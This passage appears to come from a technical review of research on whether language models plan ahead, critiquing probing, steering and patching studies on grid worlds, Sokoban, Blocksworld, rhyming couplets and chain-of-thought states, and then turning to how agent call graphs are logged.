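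A linear probe scored only 39%, and Arghal and colleagues infer that the model stores the map nonlinearly, but their design can't support this inference. A linear probe adds a contribution from the hidden state to a contribution from the coordinates, so the hidden state can raise the score for "goal" on every square equally but not on one particular square. The probe would fail even if the hidden state held the goal's row and column as two plain numbers. Predicting the row and column directly from the hidden state would be a fairer test.

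The researchers also compared the model's moves with the decoded maps. When a move was wrong on the real grid, it was right on the decoded map 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the grid's size. They attribute many of these mistakes to a faulty representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But they don't report how often such moves would be right on the decoded map by chance. That rate could be high, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The reverse comparison is more informative. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was right on the real grid 87% of the time for the smallest grids and 61% for the largest, so the model evidently had more information about the grid than the probe recovered.

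### Ten moves in one shot

To decode the plan itself, Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from the hidden states at the same three tokens. They used the moves the model actually made as labels, with 3,000 trajectories for training and 300 for testing.

Arghal and colleagues had their decoder predict all ten moves at once, with a separate slot for each move and no slot given the others' predictions. A decoder that predicted one move at a time, using its own earlier predictions, could produce much of a plan that was not in the hidden state. Given "right" as the first move, it could continue "right, right" because paths seldom double back, even if the hidden state contained nothing beyond the first move. They argue that any coherent sequence from their decoder must therefore come from the model's hidden states.

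One-shot decoding limits the decoder's ability to add moves that the hidden states don't encode, but doesn't eliminate it, because all ten slots read the same three states. If those states encode only that the first move is "right", the slots for the second and third moves can use that information to output "right" as well. The decoder has plenty of capacity for such rules, since its published dimensions imply tens of millions of weights.

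Arghal and colleagues scored the decoder by prefix accuracy, the share of episodes in which the first N predicted moves are all correct. Between the states before and after the reasoning, accuracy rose from 40% to 54% for the first move but fell from 13% to 9% for the first four. They conclude that the early states hold a longer plan and that reasoning narrows what the states hold towards the next move.

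### How far one known move can go

Their baseline is random guessing among four directions, which gets four moves in a row right 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.4% of the time. Both results are far above that, but so is a much simpler rule. Suppose that a decoder knows only the first move and always predicts that the model will keep going straight, and that the model does so 70% of the time at each later step. The decoder would then match the first N moves with probability

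P(first move right) × 0.7ᴺ⁻¹.

The 70% is an assumption for illustration. The table compares this rule with the measured results.

| Moves that must all match | Random guessing | Straight-ahead rule, before reasoning | Measured, before reasoning | Straight-ahead rule, after reasoning | Measured, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 14% | 13% | 18% | 9% |
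| 5 | 0.1% | 10% | 6% | 13% | 3% |

A decoder with no information beyond the first move could therefore match the result that looks most like a long plan. If the model went straight only 55% of the time, the rule would reach about 7% accuracy for four moves before the reasoning, and the measured 13% would be some evidence that the decoder has information about later moves. The researchers could easily count the true rate from the trajectories without running the model again.

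The difference between 13% and 9% is also small, about 12 of the 300 test trajectories. Arghal and colleagues report results for only one decoder design, with four layers, so a different design might widen or close the gap.

Even a real advantage for the earlier states might not come from a plan. The map was also more accurate before the reasoning, with about 75% of squares labelled correctly, compared with 60% afterwards. In the example with the goal three squares right and one down, a decoder given only the goal's position could pick one of the four shortest routes at random and match all four moves a quarter of the time. The decoder would then be working out the route itself from the map. As the map becomes less accurate, the later moves become harder to predict, which is the pattern Arghal and colleagues attribute to a fading plan.

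The study's design could also hide a real plan. The model reasoned afresh before each move, so it could intend "right, right, down, right" and later take the equally short path "right, right, right, down". The decoder would then be marked wrong even if it had read the original plan correctly.

The three formatting tokens may also be a poor place to look after the reasoning ends. Arghal and colleagues note that the model has usually settled on its move by then, yet the decoder recovered it only 54% of the time. The model can look up that move, and any later ones it wrote down, in its reasoning without first copying them into those tokens. A decoder that read the text of the reasoning would show how much of the plan was there.

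The decoder also predicted how many moves a path would take, with a median error of one. Arghal and colleagues see this as further evidence of a coarse plan. But the paths averaged only 4.93 moves, and the decoder predicted the exact length only 16% of the time before the reasoning and 19% after. Always guessing five might do nearly as well, and a rough estimate of the distance to the goal would be enough to beat that guess.

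Nobody changed the decoded plan to see whether the model would take a different route. Arghal and colleagues swapped hidden states between pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. Swapping a single layer changed none of 456 moves, while swapping all layers always changed the move. These swaps tested the effect of the grid's layout, not of the decoded plan, and swapping every layer at the grid's tokens is close to showing the model the other grid.

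### A stricter test in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decoded plans from a network that plays Sokoban and is not a language model. Their study has the controls that the grid-world study lacks. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

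The probes predicted two things about each square: the direction, if any, from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the player would next push a box off it. When drawn on the board as arrows, these predictions usually formed connected paths that took boxes to targets. In some cases the arrows first followed a shorter route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked.

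Bush and colleagues used linear probes with 160 weights, so the probes had little capacity to work out a route themselves. The same kind of probe did far worse when trained on the raw board, so the network must have computed something about its future moves that isn't easy to read off the board. They could also steer the network into forming and carrying out a different plan by changing its hidden states along the probes' directions.

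*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a similar result on a level with two equally good paths. When the researchers imposed a probe's direction for one of the paths, the network consistently took that path. A difference in quality between the paths cannot explain this, since they were equally good.

These networks have a grid of hidden states that lines up with the board, so researchers know where to look for the plan for each square. Language models have no such layout, so the small probes and targeted changes are harder to reproduce in them.

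### From moves to meanings

In Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs, the player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, tried to decode upcoming moves from two 7-billion-parameter language models they had trained on the puzzle. The models wrote their plans without a chain of thought. Probes on the middle and upper layers could recover a few of the coming steps, but were less accurate for steps further ahead.

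Men and colleagues used only puzzles with a single shortest solution, so equally good alternatives could not make the labels ambiguous, as they could in the grid world. But they analysed only 400 puzzles, all of which the model had solved, and trained each probe on 320 of them, which is very few for hidden states with thousands of numbers.

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) did not try to decode moves but used the same puzzle to study how the reasoning model QwQ-32B works out what the moves are when their names are misleading.

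Mystery Blocksworld renames the actions and facts in block puzzles without changing the puzzles themselves. For example, "pick up" might become "attack" and "stack" might become "overcome". The prompt states all the rules in the new terms, and a program can still check every solution. QwQ-32B solved 96% of ordinary puzzles but only 35% of the renamed ones, and its traces grew from about 3,600 tokens to 16,200. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has no training in long reasoning, dropped from 38% to zero.

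Kharlapenko and colleagues used 300 four-block puzzles, each written with 15 different sets of action names. Accuracy was 5% when the actions were "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune", and 48% when they were "whisper", "banish", "entangle" and "unmask". The researchers suggest that related words make it harder for the model to set aside their usual meanings. In an extra set where "release" meant pick up and "grasp" meant put down, accuracy was 7%. The pattern is loose, though, since a coherent set of cooking terms gave 27% and nonsense words such as "flixate" gave only 29%.

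One naming scheme used random strings of letters. QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, translated the strings back and solved 65% of the puzzles in much shorter traces. Kharlapenko and colleagues left this scheme out of the later analyses because the model had remembered what the rules meant instead of working it out.

### Extracting a vector for each action

To track an action's meaning through a trace, the researchers took windows of 100 tokens at regular intervals. In each window, they averaged the hidden states for each mention of the action's name, then averaged the results over all mentions in a batch of traces.

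The result still contains much that is unrelated to the action, such as the general style of the naming. They removed some of this by subtracting the average over all the actions in the same naming. They then averaged the centred vectors across namings, so the final vector should reflect the action's role in the puzzle and not its name.

A made-up case with two actions and hidden states of two numbers shows the effect.

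| Action | Naming 1 | Centred | Naming 2 | Centred | Average across namings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | "attack" (5, 2) | (1, 1) | "illuminate" (0, 7) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Put down | "succumb" (3, 0) | (−1, −1) | "silence" (−2, 7) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −0.5) |

The original vectors for "attack" and "illuminate" have a cosine similarity of only 0.37. After centring, their similarity is 0.71, and the similarity between "attack" and "silence" is −0.71.

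In QwQ-32B, the vectors for the same action under different namings became more alike as the reasoning went on, until their similarity levelled off at around 7,000 tokens. At about that point, the model typically stops examining single actions and starts to build chains of them. This change in the text could explain part of the convergence, since the text around an action's name in a list of steps is similar under every naming.

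Kharlapenko and colleagues also stress that the similarities between vectors for different actions became increasingly negative, but this adds little evidence because centred vectors sum to zero. If all the vectors have the same length and a vector's similarity to its counterpart rises to 0.6, its average similarity to the other three must be −0.2.

When Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ-32B's traces to its base model, the base model's vectors converged in much the same way, only slightly more slowly, so the convergence doesn't come from training in long reasoning. They conclude that language models in general adapt to new meanings in context, and that a reasoning model has the advantage of writing the long context that makes this possible. Convergence isn't enough to solve the puzzles, since it also appeared in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which solved only 8% of them under the first naming.

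### Giving the model the meanings early

Kharlapenko and colleagues next tested whether the refined vectors help. They took vectors from 7,000 tokens into correctly solved traces and inserted them much earlier in the traces for 100 other puzzles, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. Wherever the name of an action or a fact appeared, they replaced the hidden state h with a blend,

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v,

where v is the refined vector, and rescaled the result to h's original length. The model then continued from there. If the vectors carry a better understanding of the puzzle, the model should solve more puzzles with this head start.

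The table gives the average change in accuracy over 14 namings, in percentage points, with the standard error in brackets.

| Layer | Vectors from the same naming | Vectors averaged across namings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.57 (0.84) | +1.79 (0.97) |
| 30 | +0.64 (1.29) | +1.36 (1.20) |
| 40 | +0.57 (0.92) | +1.43 (0.64) |
| 50 | +0.36 (1.01) | +0.93 (0.61) |

All eight changes are positive but small. Three are statistically significant when tested individually, but none would be after a standard correction for running eight tests. The largest gain under any one naming was from 33% to 44%, or 11 more solutions on 100 puzzles, but this is the best result from four layers.

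Random vectors of the same size lowered accuracy by 0.36 points at layer 20, so disturbing the model there doesn't help by itself. They did raise accuracy in the first ten layers. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that noise in these layers weakens the words' ordinary meanings, which fits the poor results for namings with strong meanings of their own.

A stricter control assigns the right set of vectors to the wrong actions, so that "attack" might receive the vector for stacking. These shuffled vectors reduced accuracy between roughly layers 5 and 20, as expected if the match between action and vector matters. From layer 30 on, however, they helped about as much as correctly matched vectors from the same naming. This control covered fewer layers and namings, so it isn't decisive, but it weakens the late-layer results, including the one at layer 40 with the strongest statistical support.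 The benefit in late layers may come from something all the vectors share, such as a general signal that the model is well into the problem.

In two further experiments, matching vectors to the correct actions made a difference. In one, between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the names with vectors built from the averages across namings. The model did better with matched vectors than with shuffled ones. But it kept reasonable accuracy even when every action received the same vector, so it must recover the meanings from elsewhere in the text. In the other experiment, subtracting an action's own refined vector lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting a shuffled one (standard error about 1.1).

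These results make it fairly likely that the refined vectors contribute a little to solving the puzzle. The evidence that they don't depend on the naming is slightly weaker than it looks, because each average across namings seems to include the naming it was tested on. Leaving that naming out of the average would be a cleaner test.

### Representing the puzzle and representing a plan

The refined vector for "pick up" is the same whether the model is going to pick up the red block or the blue one, and a model could have it without having chosen any move, so it is not a plan. But planning depends on it, since a model without a representation of what "attack" does can't determine which moves become possible after it. Arghal and colleagues' decoder is used to look for the moves themselves in order, which would be a plan if the hidden states contained them. Their map of the grid, like the refined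 vectors, represents the problem.

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that models trained on puzzles such as Blocksworld may distinguish valid from invalid actions internally even when their output probabilities don't reflect the difference.

For this reason, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) counts something as a world representation only if a probe can recover it and it contributes causally to the model's predictions. There is some evidence that the refined vectors meet both criteria. For the ten decoded moves, there is evidence only that a probe can recover them, and the straight-ahead rule could account for much of that evidence.

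Mystery Blocksworld would be a good place to look for both kinds of representation in the same traces. If QwQ-32B can't plan until it has worked out what the actions mean, its upcoming moves should be hard to decode in the first few thousand tokens and become easier to decode at around 7,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not probe for moves, so it isn't known whether this happens.

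## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

To test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, researchers change the hidden states and check whether the output changes to match. Most of these experiments on planning use rhyming couplets or single sentences that the models wrote without a chain of thought, so they provide only indirect evidence about long reasoning traces.

### Three ways to change a hidden state

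In the earlier couplet, the first line ends in "fright", and a probe at the end of that line predicts that the next line will end in "night". Researchers have three main ways to test whether the model uses this information.

In activation patching, she runs the model on another prompt, whose first line ends in "fear", and saves the hidden state at the same position and layer. Then she runs the original prompt, swaps in the saved state and lets the model write the second line. If that line now ends in "appear", the state she replaced affects the rhyme. She repeats this many times and counts how often the model uses the new rhyme.

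Steering adds a multiple of the difference between two average states, as in the experiments on trace length. Here the difference is the average state for lines that rhyme with "fear" minus the average for lines that rhyme with "fright". If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1). With a multiplier of 1.5, a state of (1, 2.5) becomes (4, 1). Averaging removes much of what is specific to any one line, whereas a patch copies in everything from the other state.

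Feature ablation is narrower because it changes one feature at a time. An auxiliary network called a transcoder splits the output of an MLP block into thousands of features, most of which are zero on any given input. The researcher sets one feature to zero, or scales it, and measures how the probability of a particular word changes.

Any large change can damage the model, so each method needs a control.

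| Method | What changes | What the researcher measures | Control for mere damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The whole state at one position | How often the output switches to the other prompt's rhyme | A state from an unrelated sentence, or all zeros |
| Steering | The state, along one direction | How often the output switches to the target rhyme | A random vector of the same size |
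| Feature ablation | One feature or a few | Change in the probability of the expected word | The same number of randomly chosen active features |

Controls matter most when an intervention is predicted to make the model fail, because an intervention that merely damages the model can also make it fail. Damage is much less likely to make the model write a sensible line that ends in one particular new rhyme.

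### The planned rabbit

The best-known case is a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

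The words before the rhyme changed too. "Like a starving" sets up an animal, and the phrase disappeared along with "rabbit". The same representation therefore affected both the final word and the words leading up to it, which makes this a case of backward as well as forward planning.

The researchers could also steer the model toward a word that didn't rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of intervention had an effect only at the line break.

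They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. The method also requires training an auxiliary network, which takes days on a high-end processor even for a modest model. Later studies have therefore looked for the same behaviour in open models, mostly with simpler tools.

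### Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming

Hanna and Ameisen also used transcoders, but on much easier tasks. They gave Qwen3 models 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", of which 105 should be followed by "an" and the rest by "a". The smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always ranked "a" above "an". Accuracy on the "an" descriptions improved with model size, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right.

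For each description, a program picked out the planning features, which were those active at the word "is" that either promoted the upcoming noun or typically responded to texts containing it. Hanna and Ameisen set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

Zeroing the features made "an" less likely when it was correct, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct answer was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default, since the model then needs information about the noun only to produce "an". Zeroing random features also hurt performance occasionally, but boosting them never helped, so the boosting result is more convincing.

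Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, though they often got "an" wrong without it. When they failed, they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded. They seem to have a working link from the noun to the article that they activate unreliably.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly, as it might because the two words often occur together. When they changed the planning features while holding all the other features fixed, the effect became much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through intermediate features, including some that promote "an".

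In another of Hanna and Ameisen's tasks, the model completes "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". The larger models used the upcoming number to choose the verb. A sceptic could say that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, but that is harder to argue for "is 1". Small models produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb. On a similar task with Spanish articles, the models had few planning features and the interventions had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan one common pattern at a time.

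### Little preparation for a rhyme

In these sentences the planned word is only two tokens away. Couplets require the model to look further ahead, and the Qwen3 models did less well on them. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is good evidence of forward planning.

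To look for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so there was no clear evidence that steering had changed the earlier words to lead up to that rhyme.

The model may do little to prepare for the rhyme because it can retrieve it when needed. Towards the end of the second line, features that signal an approaching line ending became active, and the model attended back to the first line to retrieve the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted these features near the start of the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early.

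A few couplets showed local exceptions, in which a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the models in the middle of ordinary stories. Even in the largest model, only 10% of the outputs contained the target word, prepared for it in their wording and stayed coherent.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining may do little to encourage planning. The model always sees the correct preceding words, even where it would have written something else, so failing to plan carries little penalty. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own text, so failing to plan can lower its reward. If this is right, training models to reason at length may encourage more planning than these experiments found. The Qwen3 models can write long reasoning traces, but the couplet prompts included an instruction that turned this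 off.

### A rhyme that is decodable but unused

Ma and Rui compared what a probe finds with what the model uses at the same position in the same model. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of several sizes, up to 70 billion parameters. Claude wrote 1,200 couplets, and the models replaced the second lines with their own. Ma and Rui then used linear probes to try to predict the rhyme word from hidden states at different positions.

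The rhyme word came on average about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, linear probes predicted the eighth token ahead no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. In couplets, probes at the line break did far better. In the largest model of each family, they also clearly beat probes placed one token later, so the rhyme information was concentrated at the line break. For Gemma-3, the accuracy gap between these two positions grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

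Judging by the probes alone, all three large models seem to plan the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then patched the states there, using five pairs of prompts and 20 samples per pair. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the states at every layer.

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
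| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information that the probe found at the line break. The other models produced the rhyme using the last word of the first line directly, and the copy of that information at the line break had no effect.

Patching one layer at a time showed where the change happens in Gemma-3-27B. In the early layers, patching the last word redirected the rhyme, but patching the line break did not. This reversed around layer 30, and at layer 33 a patch at the line break redirected 63% of the rhymes. With only five pairs of prompts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui tested steering vectors on more data and found the same pattern.

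Gemma has separate tokens for the comma and the line break, while Qwen and Llama combine them into one token. This difference can't fully explain the result, because the smaller Gemma models also separate them and showed no effect at the line break.

Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. They ranked heads by how strongly the line break attended to the last word. The top three gave that word at least 95% of their attention. Replacing the output of any one head had no effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. Replacing the top five redirected 46% of the rhymes.

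Some of what these heads write at the line break could come from other words, so Ma and Rui also tested the last word's contribution alone. They ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced and saved each head's output at the line break. They then inserted only those outputs into a fresh run of the original prompt. Doing this with the same five heads redirected 57% of the rhymes, which was about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Using randomly chosen heads had no effect.

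The 90% may be too high, because five heads was the best of several group sizes tried on the same few prompts. Adding more heads weakened the effect, to 32% with 15 heads. A few heads probably do carry most of the information about the rhyme, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

### Is planning universal?

Maar and colleagues, by contrast, call implicit planning a universal mechanism. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

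For each of ten rhymes, they averaged the hidden states over 85 first lines. They then steered one token at a time by adding 1.5 times the difference between two of these averages. Steering the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but steering the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2-9B and Gemma3-27B.

The two studies agree on the measurements where they overlap, though Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2-9B. They differ over whether an effect at the last word counts as planning. Suppose the first line ends in "sick" and a researcher steers the model's state at that word towards lines that end in "pain". The later layers then process the line as if it ended in something like "pain". A model that looks back for a rhyme only when it needs one will rhyme with "pain" even if it never planned to. An effect at the last word therefore can't distinguish a plan for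 the next rhyme from a memory of the previous one. The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own.

Maar and colleagues' evidence for backward planning doesn't have this problem. In one example, Gemma2-9B had to rhyme with "wing" and wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues then removed the first line and the final word, leaving "Soaring above bathed in a golden", and had the model choose the last word without steering. If it often chooses a word like "light", the earlier words have prepared for the rhyme.

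In every model, the intended rhyme appeared more often than chance would predict. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found little preparation in Qwen3. But they kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, so the steering alone could have produced the rhyme and hidden a modest contribution from the wording.

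Maar and colleagues' test could err in the other direction, by indicating planning where there is none. Many words in "-ight", such as "night", "light" and "bright", are related in meaning, so the steering vector may encode a topic as well as a sound. A line about darkness leads naturally to "night" even if the model has not planned the rhyme.

Any real preparation may also cover only the last few words. In Gemma2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affected word choice only near the end of the second line. That fits the local planning that Hanna and Ameisen saw in the phrase "in the night".

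The models also seem to plan a sound more than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer them between "night" and "light", which rhyme, they could change a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma2-9B and 50% in Gemma3-27B. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the plan was for a particular word.

They also ran a version of the "a" or "an" test with questions. When they steered a model at the end of a question towards a noun that needs the other article, its choice of article shifted, and this happened in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models always chose "a", but both results can hold because the criteria differ. A model can become slightly more likely to write "an" and still almost always write "a".

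A further experiment tests whether the model plans its answer or only follows a grammatical habit. Gemma3-27B had to say how many keys remain if 4 out of 7 are lost, with an answer that began "Now there". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards the answer "1", it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. The steering must have changed something about the number itself and not only the verb, because the model never answered "1" when they added "is" to the prompt without steering. Steering worked unusually well on this question. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, it produced "1" only 9% of the time.

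### Moving a thought into a run without one

Two studies apply patching to a chain of thought. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics problems, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with only the answer allowed. They took the hidden state at one token of the reasoning, inserted it in the same layer at the end of the answer-only prompt, and let the model continue.

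For over 99% of the problems, at least one such patch produced the right answer. Without a patch, the two models answered only 9% and 20% of the problems correctly. But testing 17 layers at each token of a 170-token chain allows almost 2,900 attempts at one problem, so a single success is weak evidence. When the researchers replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same size, 21% of the patches still worked. Some of the successes may therefore come from merely disturbing the model.

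In Llama, 42% of patches from verbs worked, compared with 13% of patches from numbers used in a calculation. Patches from the first quarter of the chain worked more often than those from the last quarter (34% against 22%). If the states mostly carried the answer, patches from numbers and from late in the chain should have worked more often, because the answer and the intermediate results appear late and as numbers. Patches from verbs and names more often led the model to write out its reasoning, so many of these may have worked by starting the model on a solution, which it then had to complete.

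A follow-up from November 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extends the method to 25 tasks and three late layers. On average, 17% of the chain's states recovered the right answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen. Without a patch, the models' accuracy was 46% and 52%, so a typical patch made the answer worse. Patches helped with arithmetic. On one set of multistep calculations, Llama answered 0.4% correctly without a patch, while 11% of its states recovered the answer.

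A linear probe predicted which states would work, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Early states work more often, so a probe could score above chance just by detecting a token's position in the chain. To check this, the researchers trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. These probes scored only 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen.

For each question, they then averaged the states that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had failed. They rotated the last state of the answer-only prompt to point in the resulting direction, keeping the state's length the same. Accuracy rose to 85% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, above the 69% and 77% achieved with a full chain of thought. The responses averaged only 19 tokens. When they rotated the state towards the average of the failed states instead, accuracy fell to 9% and 16%. Both averages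 came from the same chain and layer, so changing the state can't by itself explain the difference.

The comparison with the chain of thought is misleading, however, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide which states had worked and then tested the direction on the same question. On a yes-or-no question, some states will push the model towards "yes" and others towards "no", so a direction averaged from the states that gave the right answer will score well even if the chain contained no reliable information. On the yes-or-no and true-or-false tasks, 46% of Qwen's states recovered the answer, about what random pushes would produce. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task did no better than the unmodified prompt.

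The arithmetic results are harder to explain this way, since a random perturbation is unlikely to produce the right number. On the grade-school problems, Llama wrote brief calculations after the change, averaging 39 tokens instead of 179. This is fairly good evidence that a single state can contain enough information to trigger a correct solution. It is not evidence of a plan, because the states came from text the model had already begun to write and may summarise that text. Inserting a state into a different prompt also doesn't show that the model used it in the original chain. Neither model was trained in long reasoning.

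### What a test on a long trace would need

Researchers have steered reasoning models' decisions to call a tool and the length of their traces, as well as the route a Sokoban network takes. None of these studies changed a decoded plan for the steps of a long trace and checked whether the steps changed to match.

Such a test could return to the quadratic equations, using those that the model sometimes solves by factoring and sometimes with the formula. The researcher would patch the states from which a probe best predicts the method, at positions before the trace mentions it, and count how many traces switch methods.

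The replacement state has to come from a different equation, because two runs with the same text so far have identical hidden states, even if random sampling later leads them to different methods. But this state may also carry that equation's numbers, which could change the method by themselves. A good control is a state from a third equation that the model solves by the original method. It brings in just as much information from another equation but should not change the method.

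If patching a state changes nothing, the model may have a plan elsewhere. Patching the line break had no effect on Qwen3-32B because the model could still attend to the rhyme word, and in a reasoning trace a model can attend to the question and everything it has written. Researchers should therefore patch groups of positions as well as single ones. But replacing every state in the question is in effect asking a different question, so a change in the model's method would be unsurprising.

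A patch may affect a model's later reasoning only through the text the model writes, a problem that hardly arises in a couplet. If the patch makes the model write "I'll use the formula", that sentence could determine everything after it, as resampling experiments suggest. To test whether the hidden state has an effect of its own, a researcher could make the patched and unpatched runs begin with the same neutral sentences and check whether the patch still changes the method the model uses afterwards.

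She could test for backward planning by adapting Maar and colleagues' method. She would cut each patched trace just before the model names or applies the formula, then have the model continue from the text without the patch. If the model has already listed the values of a, b and c, it should choose the formula more often than it does after an unpatched opening.

Testing ten layers at five positions, with 100 traces for each patch as in the resampling example, would take 5,000 patched traces, or 35 million tokens at 7,000 tokens per trace. She could generate far fewer tokens by stopping each trace once the method is clear, but she would then miss cases where the model switches methods later.

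## How analysing an agent's call graph differs

An agent's call graph records a run from outside the model. Each node is a call to a model, a tool or a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts), and each edge shows which call led to which. Anyone who operates the agent can log these calls, even without access to the model's weights. The calls often come in a sensible order that looks like a plan, but the graph alone doesn't show whether that order came from the model, from instructions in the prompt or from the software around the model.

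### Logging a run

Suppose an agent has to fix a failing test in an online shop's code. The test computes the average price of the items in an empty cart, and the code crashes because it divides by zero. After every edit, the agent's harness (the code around the model) automatically formats the code and runs the tests. The log might look like this.

| Time | Call | What started it |
|---|---|---|
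| 0 s | Model call A | The user's request |
| 5 s | Read the test | Model call A |
| 6 s | Model call B | The result of the read |
| 10 s | Read the cart code | Model call B |
| 11 s | Model call C | The result of the read |
| 17 s | Edit the cart code | Model call C |
| 18 s | Format the cart code | The harness's rule |
| 19 s | Run the tests | The harness's rule |
| 22 s | Model call D | The test results |

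Developers commonly store such a log as a tree of spans. Each span records one operation, its start and end times, and the ID of the span that contains it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, gives each kind of operation a fixed name, such as "chat" for a model call, "execute_tool" for a tool call and "invoke_agent" for starting an agent. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring tools, advises that when one agent calls a sub-agent, the calling agent should log the invocation and the sub-agent should log its own calls under its own name.

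OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* uses one span for each request to a model, ending when the model responds or calls a tool, however long it reasons first. The log may not contain the reasoning, because the standard includes message text only if the developer opts in.

The tree also doesn't always show what started a call. If every model and tool call sits directly under the agent, the automatic formatting and test run look the same as tool calls the model requested.

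### Loops and fixed graphs

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's reusable template, which exists before the agent receives a task, from the structure that a particular run uses. In the repair, the template is the loop between the model and its tools, plus the rule about formatting and testing. This run has one edit, but another run of the same template could have five.

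Agents vary widely in how much the template settles in advance. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and classed 42 as agent loops, in which a model repeatedly reads a growing context and chooses the next action. If the model writes a plan, that plan is only text in the context. The model can replace it partway through without the software marking the change, and nobody can reliably reconstruct afterwards which plan governed which action.

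Wei proposes an alternative in which a planner, possibly a language model, writes a graph of steps before the work starts. A scheduler then runs each step after the steps it depends on have finished. The graph can change during the run only if the planner issues a new numbered version, so every logged action belongs to a known plan.

To compare the two designs, Wei works through a bug fix with two searches, two file reads, an analysis, two alternative patches, a test run, a documentation update and a report. The loop takes 11 turns, while the fixed graph takes six rounds because it runs independent steps, such as the two searches, at the same time. This is an illustration, not an experiment, and it assumes that the planner identifies every dependency correctly. If the planner failed to record that the analysis needs both files, the scheduler could start the analysis before both had been read.

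A fixed call graph makes it easier to tell which plan the agent was following, but the order of the calls is then not evidence of planning during the run. The scheduler would produce the same order even if the model carrying out each step had no information about the next one.

### Plans that agents declare and drop

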